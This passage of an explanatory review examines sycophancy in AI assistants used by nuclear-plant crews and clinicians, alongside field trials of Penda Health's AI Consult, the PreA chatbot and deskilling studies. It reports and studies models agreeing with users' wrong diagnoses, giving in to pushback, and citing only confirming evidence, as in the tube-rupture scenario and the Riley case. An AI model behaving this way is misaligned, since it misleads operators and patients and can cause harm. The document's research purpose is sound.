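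Challenging the first diagnosis does not always work, especially if an assistant has supported it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. In 2025 an AI's answers convinced Riley that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and they said the AI was wrong. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him. Riley was a patient rather than an operator, and nobody can know what he would have decided without the AI.

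Doctors call a similar failing premature closure, and an assistant may show something like it too. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conversations that ended in a correct diagnosis improved with additional turns, while unsuccessful ones did not. The model became more confident as conversations went on, but higher confidence did not go with better accuracy.

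### Why models agree with their users

The usual explanation for sycophancy is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score highly whether or not they are correct. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* adds that assuming the user is right is an easy way to appear helpful.

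One public incident supports this explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for weakening another reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

But human approval is probably not the whole cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models are much weaker than the best current ones. If some of the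 example answers came from older chatbots, human approval may also have affected the scores indirectly.

A plant therefore can't tell how sycophantic an assistant is from the way its developer trained it, and would have to test it.

### How agreement could prolong a tube rupture

Suppose a steam line and a tube in steam generator A break at the same time, as in the harder Halden scenario, so the usual radiation signals are missing. The crew sees the pressure fall and concludes that the steam line is the only fault. An operator asks the assistant which readings confirm a steam line break. It answers that the reactor is cooling, steam pressure is low and radiation readings are normal. This is all true, but it leaves out the water level in A, which keeps rising after the crew has shut off the feedwater. A steam line break alone would not explain that. The crew becomes more confident and stops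 looking for a second fault, while radioactive water continues to leak into A.

The evidence for this sequence varies from step to step:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The crew misses the tube rupture | Shown in the Halden simulator, where crews had no assistant |
| The crew puts its own diagnosis into the question | Inferred for crews, though people often word web searches to fit what they already believe |
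| The assistant agrees and gives plausible reasons | Shown in tests of models, many of them medical |
| The crew becomes more confident | Shown in a laboratory puzzle and in personal disputes, inferred for crews |
| The crew stops looking | Inferred, though people were less inclined to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with an explanation |

A leading question can shape the answer even when the assistant notices the mistake. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption in a patient's question. In three, the correction made up 5% or less of the text. The physicians also found that when a question assumed a diagnosis, such as lymphoma, models discussed that diagnosis without first asking about the patient's other symptoms.

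### How often models give in

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions about mathematics and medicine. The researchers objected to the models' answers in four increasingly forceful ways, from simple disagreement to a made-up citation. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, but they changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66%. The remaining changes were from wrong to right, which the researchers also counted as sycophancy. The smaller figure is the better guide to harm, since a crew that is right would want the assistant to change a wrong answer.

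The wording of an objection makes a large difference to how an assistant responds. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) repeated the SycEval method on small open models in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. When the user named a specific alternative instead of only doubting the answer, the share of model answers that matched the user's rose by 14 to 50 percentage points. A crew member who says "I think it's a steam line break" may therefore influence an assistant much more than one who asks whether it is sure.

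SycEval also found that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer. Gupta and colleagues traced much of this to wording, because some of the early objections named an alternative and the matching later ones did not. When both named one, models gave in more often to the later objection in three of five set-ups. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) also found that models gave in more often to later objections, in 1.2 million trials with five open models. The models endorsed a false medical claim 2.53% of the time when it was in the user's first message, but gave in 6.99% of the time when the user made the claim after a correct answer.

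Models in that study also gave in more often to users who said they were physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%). Gringras had found that models withhold less information from doctors than from patients, so a professional operator may get fuller answers and more agreement. Even when the researchers put the right answer in the models' instructions, the models gave in to 6.3% of later objections, so connecting an assistant to a plant's procedures would probably not solve the problem.

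A request can also contain a false premise that the user never states as an opinion. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models for text that treated a drug's generic and brand names as two different drugs. An example would be a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. The models could match the generic and brand names, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers told these two models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, they each rejected 94% of the requests and gave the correct reason. After further training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on similar requests about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, but it failed to comply with 5 of 20 valid requests.

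Newer models adopt a user's mistaken diagnosis less often, but they still do it. Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Another model played a patient who asserted a wrong diagnosis in three successive messages without adding new symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's diagnosis their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. In those close cases, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

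GPT-5.6 Luna changed its first choice in 41.5% of the conversations about close alternatives, usually to a third diagnosis rather than the one the patient proposed. Most of the changes in the study came only after the patient pushed back, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain them. Some may have been improvements, because the count includes cases where the model's first choice was wrong. But a test that counted only agreement would miss cases where a crew argued an assistant out of the right diagnosis without getting it to agree with the wrong one they proposed.

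Telling a model to put accuracy first can greatly reduce sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. The models failed in 26.2% to 64.4% of 390 scenarios. The instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. It also made most of the models less responsive to users' feelings, which would matter less to a reactor crew than to someone in distress. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, mostly in everyday matters, and failures were least common in science and technology.

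### When a clinician gives the model a wrong list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied a situation closer to that of a crew consulting an assistant. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, first alone and then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. They instructed the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they had alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning. An expert's list that contained the right diagnosis raised the average by 20.4 points, although some of that gain probably came from copying the list.

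The wrong lists came with harmful next steps, such as tests or treatments that could delay the right care. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that experts rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%. Keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs reduced the average share repeated across models from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter kept 73% of the helpful steps from expert lists.

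Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models, sometimes for the right diagnosis and sometimes for a plausible wrong one. Their two measures are the adoption and resistance rates with the roles reversed, since here the person gives the advice and the model decides whether to take it:

| Model | Accepted a correct argument when wrong | Kept its answer against a wrong argument when right |
|---|---|---|
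| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% |

GPT-4o's agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician's diagnosis was correct. GPT-5 with high reasoning was a much better check on mistaken clinicians, but when it was wrong, it rejected about three in four correct arguments. A plant that tested only whether an assistant kept its answer when challenged would favour a model that crews could seldom correct.

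### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who used the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the chatbot more and thought its answers were better. The effect may be smaller in technical diagnosis, where, unlike in a personal dispute, an instrument reading can prove someone wrong.

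Bo and colleagues studied a task closer to fault-finding. They asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot that had instructions to support their beliefs for one program but not the other. On average, the students achieved 4.78% of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot and 49.29% with the other. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two.

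The contrast was probably larger than it would be in a plant. One chatbot was deliberately agreeable, and both received information about the students' misconceptions, which the researchers' software had identified using the answer key. An ordinary assistant would not have that information about a crew. The students were also novices. Still, the result shows that agreement can spoil a technical diagnosis without the user noticing.

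*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this could happen to someone who reasons well and hears nothing false. The person treats examples that the assistant chose to fit a hypothesis as if they were independent evidence for it. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 70% chance that the steam line is the only fault. The assistant lists three facts, and the crew takes each to be twice as likely if that diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 7:3 to 56:3, or about 95%. But if the assistant would have found three supporting facts whichever diagnosis was right, its answer is no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 70%.

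In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Participants told GPT-5.1 their guess, received another sequence and guessed again. With GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9% found the rule, yet people became more confident. When the sequences came from a fixed random list of even numbers, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5% found it.

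### Recording a diagnosis without showing it to the assistant

A website on AI in nuclear operations gives conflicting advice about when to consult an assistant. Its *Automation Bias* entry recommends that operators form and record their own assessment first, so that the assistant's answer does not anchor their judgement. Its *Sycophancy* entry recommends consulting the assistant before forming an assessment, so that the operator's view does not bias the answer.

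The crew can meet both aims by writing down its diagnosis, giving the assistant only the plant data, and then comparing its diagnosis with the assistant's. The *Sycophancy* entry also suggests leaving the operator's position out of the question put to the assistant.

The evidence for withholding the crew's view from the assistant is indirect but fairly good. In Everett and colleagues' trial of opinion order, the AI repeated doctors' diagnoses far more often when it had seen them. In pilot sessions, Bo and colleagues found that open questions, such as asking what was wrong with the code, revealed little of what students believed, and that the agreeable chatbot and the ordinary one behaved alike when given such questions.

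Suppose crews misdiagnose 20% of disguised ruptures, and an assistant that sees only the plant data makes the same mistake 10% of the time, independently of the crew, and is otherwise right. It would agree with a mistaken crew in 2% of ruptures and with a correct crew in 72%, so the chance that they are both wrong when they agree is 2 in 74, or about 2.7%. If seeing the crew's diagnosis raised the assistant's chance of agreeing to 30% for mistaken crews and 97% for correct ones, the chance that they are both wrong when they agree would rise to about 7.2%. The assistant would also contradict only 14 of every 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 18.

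Real errors would be less independent, because a disguised rupture can mislead both the crew and the assistant. The crew's choice of readings can also reveal its diagnosis. If the crew reports only the pressure and the state of the steam line, the assistant will probably reach the same conclusion. Software that sent a fixed set of readings from every generator would reduce this problem.

Withholding the crew's diagnosis protects only the assistant's first answer. If that answer differs from the crew's, the crew will probably discuss the disagreement with the assistant, and 94% of the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came after the first reply. The display could keep the first answer visible, and the crew could ask later questions in a new conversation. Withholding the diagnosis also gives up any benefit from the crew's knowledge, and that benefit may be large when the crew is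 right.

When a crew must share its diagnosis, careful wording can limit the harm if the diagnosis is wrong. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 65.1% of cases when given a wrong list from a clinician, down from 75.5%. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident eliminated the drop. Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* found that models were more likely to endorse a user's argument when it came as a follow-up objection than when they saw both arguments together. A crew could therefore ask the assistant to compare a steam line break with a tube rupture without saying which it favours.

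### Assistants that argue against the crew

The *Sycophancy* entry also proposes an AI agent whose specific job is to challenge a consensus. Batista and Griffiths' experiment modestly supports this idea. When they told GPT-5.1 to choose sequences that contradicted each person's guess, 14.1% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it behaved as usual. But about twice that 14.1% share found it with random sequences. Examples that contradict a guess still depend on the guess, which may be why they helped less than a wider sample of the evidence.

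An assistant that objects to every diagnosis gives the crew no information about which ones are wrong. Suppose its objections lead crews to correct half of their wrong diagnoses and abandon 10% of their right ones. If crews are wrong 20% of the time, then in 100 consultations they correct ten wrong diagnoses and abandon eight right ones. If they are wrong 5% of the time, they correct two or three and abandon nine or ten, so the assistant could make a good crew worse.

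A narrower task seems more promising. The crew could ask the assistant which readings their diagnosis does not explain. In the tube rupture, a good answer would name the rising level in A. An assistant that found no conflicting reading could say so instead of inventing an objection. The question might still not overcome fixation, since the crew at Three Mile Island had seen the high temperatures and explained them away. A simulator trial would need to record whether the assistant mentioned the right reading and whether the crew reconsidered their diagnosis.

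## Field studies of assistants in working clinics

Clinics in Kenya and hospitals in China have used assistants with thousands of patients. Studies at these sites can show whether clinicians make fewer errors overall with an assistant, which trials with planted errors can't. The field studies reveal much less about how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

### Penda Health's study in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant Penda had built on GPT-4o. In an earlier version, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. In the version studied, the software automatically sends the notes to the model whenever a clinician completes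 part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to another field. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The model also writes a reason and a suggested action.

AI Consult is therefore partly an alarm, and researchers can measure how often visits contain errors when it gives no warning. Physicians who later graded the visits found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of those that ended with a red light for diagnosis and in 20.5% of those that ended with a green one.

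From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The two groups handled 39,579 visits between them (the study's abstract gives 39,849). In the control group the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its advice without showing it. A panel of 108 physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results from March 1, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool, with error rates worked out from the published reductions:

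| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Part of the gain may reflect more thorough notes rather than better care, because the physicians saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

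The results also include the effect of coaching. During the first month, when Penda also made the software faster, diagnostic errors fell by 6.4% and treatment errors by 4.3%, but chance could explain both declines. From March, Penda had a colleague in each clinic promote the assistant and told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. Clinicians with AI Consult eventually left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the control group, where warnings were recorded but not shown to clinicians.

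OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the physicians who graded the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Blind grading protects against some bias, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025, and phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning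 with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

The trial did not confirm a benefit to patients. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group.

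The trial confirmed that the records improved. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). The odds ratio for treatment plans was 1.71. But the trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly.

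These results are compatible with the earlier study, because most errors in primary care don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' panel found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. If AI Consult reduced failures by 13%, about the same as the earlier reduction in treatment errors, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so its control group may have included clinicians who had just been using the assistant.

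Tests on written cases have produced more clearly favourable results. In Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, 250 Chinese physicians wrote treatment plans for lung cancer cases. Their plans scored 12.87 points out of 100 higher with an assistant than without help, and 5.22 points higher than with a search tool that used the same knowledge base. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a test in Rwanda in which models working alone scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The results for written cases and real patients differ partly because researchers measured different things. Written answers improved in Nairobi too, but it is uncertain whether patients recovered more often.

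### Harmful advice in clinic records

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a field estimate of how often clinicians follow wrong advice. It covers the version of AI Consult that clinicians had to request. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, comparing the clinician's note before the advice, the advice itself and the final note.

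The reviewers judged that 115 of the answers (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate drug. The final note fully reflected these recommendations in 25 cases and partly reflected them in 42, which together are 58% of the 115 cases and 4.6% of all consultations. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed as a result.

The researchers contrast the 58% with the 22% of beneficial advice that clinicians followed, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. That comparison is unreliable because a clinician had to change the note to count as following beneficial advice, but would often appear to have followed harmful advice by ignoring it. When the researchers re-examined the 37 answers that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already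 written down. Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of consultations, so inertia could explain much of the difference.

The 58% also can't be converted into a resistance rate, because it isn't limited to cases where the clinician was right at first. Clinicians may also have made decisions before asking for advice but not yet written them down.

Reviewers also differed in their judgements of harm. Penda's own quality team had audited 100 early uses of the same version and found no unsafe answers among the 99 with enough detail to assess. If 7.8% of answers were really harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards.

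In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the newer version. They rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 82 warnings not rated safe and appropriate, the other 634 involved good advice that the clinician had presumably not fully followed. Clinicians therefore seem to have overridden right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, as one would expect when most of the advice is right.

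### What the PreA classifier could have missed

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. Consultations then took 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used PreA.

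To test whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 576 notes about patients who had used PreA ("assisted" notes) from 300 about patients who had not. On the third of the notes used for testing, its F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81). F1 combines precision (the share of notes labelled as assisted that were assisted) with recall (the share of assisted notes that the classifier found). Labelling each note by coin toss would also score about 0.57, because about two thirds of the notes were assisted. The researchers call the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content.

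The test could easily have missed specialists who followed wrong advice. A classifier detects consistent differences between two sets of notes, but wrong advice may add an infection to one note and remove a heart problem from another. If specialists had adopted a wrong diagnosis in 5% of assisted consultations, that would have affected only 29 of the 576 notes. A classifier that identified all 29 would still have done no better than chance on the rest. The researchers also compared the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group, but replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one doesn't change the number.

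The trial's researchers had specialists view the reports on patients' phones to prevent direct copying. This made copying unlikely, but specialists could still adopt a report's diagnosis and write it in their own words. They also treated patients from every group, so any habits they picked up from the reports could have spread to their other notes.

Other results suggest that the reports did influence decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named preliminary diagnostic suggestions among PreA's most valuable features. The report's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of all cases, and in more than 90% of those where the notes contained a diagnosis. Specialists may have followed the reports or reached the same conclusions independently. Reports on the control patients, hidden from their specialists, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, as hidden suggestions did in Cusacovich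 and colleagues' simulated consultations, but the control patients never spoke to PreA.

### Incident reports

Any member of Penda's staff can report a safety concern, and staff filed 12 reports during Korom and colleagues' study. Seven were about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, and five were about patients in the control group. None described a new risk created by the assistant's advice. In three of the seven, the assistant failed to suggest a safer alternative: a child with a misdiagnosed stomach ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician missed. The researchers count these as failures to prevent harm. The assistant could also have contributed to them as omission errors, if the clinicians took the lack of a warning as approval.

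In another three of the seven, the assistant had produced a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In one, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red warnings that recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not display red warnings reliably. A young adult with chest pain died in the control group, where the assistant had produced warnings that the clinician could not see.

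Voluntary reports are a poor basis for estimating an error rate, because someone has to notice that something went wrong, suspect that the assistant's advice contributed, and report it. Wrong advice that does no visible harm is rarely reported, nor is harm that appears weeks later at another hospital. If the clinician used a private chatbot account, investigators might never learn that a chatbot was consulted.

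Staff filed about 0.3 reports per 1,000 visits in Korom and colleagues' study. In the later trial, researchers telephoned patients and recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths among 9,347 patients, or about 3.5 per 1,000 patients. The two figures count different kinds of event, and independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 to the assistant, but the gap shows that the number of events recorded depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. The absence of reports about harmful advice is therefore weak evidence that clinicians did not follow any.

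### Why net effects are easier to measure

A randomised field study can measure an assistant's net effect by comparing final error rates in the groups with and without it, even if no one knows which of the assistant's answers were wrong. The probability that a clinician follows wrong advice is harder to find, because many probabilities can produce the same net effect.

Korom and colleagues' results imply about 55 fewer diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. This net figure doesn't show how many new errors the assistant caused. It might have led clinicians to correct 60 errors and make 5 new ones, or to correct 150 and make 95. If the clinician was right at first and the assistant was wrong in 100 of the 1,000 visits, clinicians would have abandoned a right answer in 5% of those 100 visits in the first case and 95% in the second.

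An analyst could still use the net effect to estimate an error probability for the same assistant in similar clinics. But if Penda switched to a model that was wrong half as often, the new errors would fall from 5 to about 2 or 3 in one case and from 95 to about 48 in the other. The analyst could not predict the error rate after the switch without knowing which case applied.

### What a clinic would have to log

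To recover the probability of following wrong advice, a clinic would need five kinds of record. Penda's studies already had most of them in some form:

| Record | Why it matters | What Penda's studies had |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's decision before the advice | Shows whether the clinician was first right or wrong | The note at that moment, without any unwritten decisions |
| The exact advice, and whether the clinician saw it | Separates advice that clinicians rejected from advice they never read | The text, but no acknowledgements early in the 2025 study |
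| The final decision and what was done for the patient | Shows whether wrong advice led to a wrong action | The final note and some follow-up |
| An independent grade of the advice | Identifies the wrong answers | Grades for samples; in the 2024 audit, the graders also saw the clinician's response |
| Hidden advice for a comparison group | Shows how often clinicians make the same mistake unaided | Shadow mode in the 2025 study |

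With these records, researchers could measure how often clinicians who were right at first switched to the assistant's wrong answer when its advice was visible. Subtracting the rate at which clinicians made the same switch when the advice was hidden would give the effect of the advice. The records should also include the model's version and instructions.

The samples would have to be large. If 4.2% of red warnings are unsafe, as in the trial, physicians would have to grade about 4,800 warnings in each group to find 200 unsafe ones. Two hundred would be enough to estimate the share that clinicians followed in each group to within about seven percentage points, but fewer would remain after excluding cases where the clinician was wrong at first.

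Grading mistakes are a more serious problem when wrong advice is rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that graders recognise all 40 but also mark 3% of the right answers as wrong. They would mark 69 answers as wrong, and about 29 of those (42%) would be right. Clinicians who followed those 29 answers would appear to have followed wrong advice. Having a second physician grade every answer marked as wrong would remove many of these mistakes, and later test results or a confirmed diagnosis could settle some of the rest.

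## Performance when the assistant is unavailable or degraded

Operators who are used to an assistant will sometimes have to work without it, or with one that has become slow or less accurate. How well they cope depends on whether they know something is wrong and how much they can still do unaided.

### Sudden loss, known degradation and unnoticed degradation

An assistant can suddenly stop answering. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failure in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. A crew that lost its assistant during a tube rupture would have to find its place in the written procedure and continue the diagnosis from the instruments. It might also lose the conversation, including any reasoning that nobody had written down. A second assistant from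 another company would not help if both relied on the same network provider.

In a known degradation, the assistant still works, but operators can see that it is slow or restricted, for example because it can't search the plant's documents. They have to decide which questions it can still answer and how long to wait. Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to give up language models for four working days. Some put tasks off until they could use the models again, and participants often underestimated how long work would take without them. The volunteers had no emergency to handle, but both habits would be dangerous for operators working to a deadline. In the earlier example, a crew with 30 minutes to isolate a generator had about a 2% chance of running out of time. If the crew first waits ten minutes for an answer that never comes, the chance rises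 to 50%. A rule to give up after two minutes would keep it between 5% and 6%.

An assistant can degrade without operators noticing. It still answers at its usual speed, but its answers are vaguer or more often wrong, perhaps because the provider has changed the model. Operators have no reason to change how they work, so only their routine checks can protect them. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an independent test found that it performed poorly. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed the problem. That model was a discrete aid and may never have worked well, but routine use could also fail to reveal that an assistant had got worse.

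Operators would find it hard to detect a decline in an assistant's accuracy from their own experience. Suppose its error rate rises from 5% to 15%. An operator who asked 20 questions and recognised every wrong answer would see no more than one about 18% of the time. At the original 5% rate, the operator would see two or more about 26% of the time. A plant could instead use software to ask the assistant 100 questions with known answers every night and warn staff if ten or more answers were wrong. This test would detect the decline on about 94% of nights, and would give a false alarm on about 3% of nights when the error rate was still 5%. It would miss a decline on subjects that the questions did not cover.

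### Disengagement after generic answers

Vague answers could also do harm after the assistant has recovered. The *Automation Bias* entry proposes that if an assistant's output is consistently generic, which it calls "slop", operators may stop evaluating it and then ignore an important warning. For example, an assistant might spend months telling a crew to monitor all parameters and follow approved procedures. If during a disguised tube rupture it reports in its third paragraph that the level in generator A is rising with the feedwater shut off, the crew may not read that far.

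A crew that ignores everything the assistant says shows the reverse of automation bias. Its resistance rate is 100% and its adoption rate is zero, so it would get a perfect score in an experiment that planted only wrong answers. The failure would appear only in cases where the crew was wrong and the assistant was right.

The entry supports the proposal with an analogy to false alarms, not with measurements of operators using assistants. The analogy is imperfect because a false alarm is wrong and interrupts people, whereas a generic answer is usually true and wastes a little reading time. People who have just asked a question also have a reason to read the reply, so they seem more likely to disengage when the assistant comments without being asked. Researchers could test the idea by giving some crews generic comments and others specific ones for several sessions, then showing both groups the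 same important warning and counting how many act on it.

### Loss of an existing skill

People may perform badly without an assistant because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or only just switched to working unaided and need time to adjust. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the loss of a skill "deskilling" and the failure to develop one "never-skilling". Deskilling calls for retraining, and never-skilling calls for teaching the skill before people get the assistant. A drop in performance caused by the switch might disappear after a little unaided work.

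The best-known evidence of deskilling concerns image-recognition software, not a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

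Other changes could explain some or all of the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres that never used the software. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected less carefully, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The rate fell most at centres where it had been unusually high, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the change among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance.

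Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without the software, and retraining would do little about that. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further study.

The Polish figures also show that a comparison made only after adoption can mislead. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software and 22.4% without it, so the software appeared to raise detection by about three percentage points. But the assisted rate was no better than the 28.4% doctors had achieved before they had the software, and may have been worse. An analyst who measured assisted and unassisted error rates only after a plant had adopted an assistant could make the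 same mistake.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a single Japanese centre that had similar software in half its examination rooms. They followed doctors for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Without the software, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly attributed the Polish fall especially to less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

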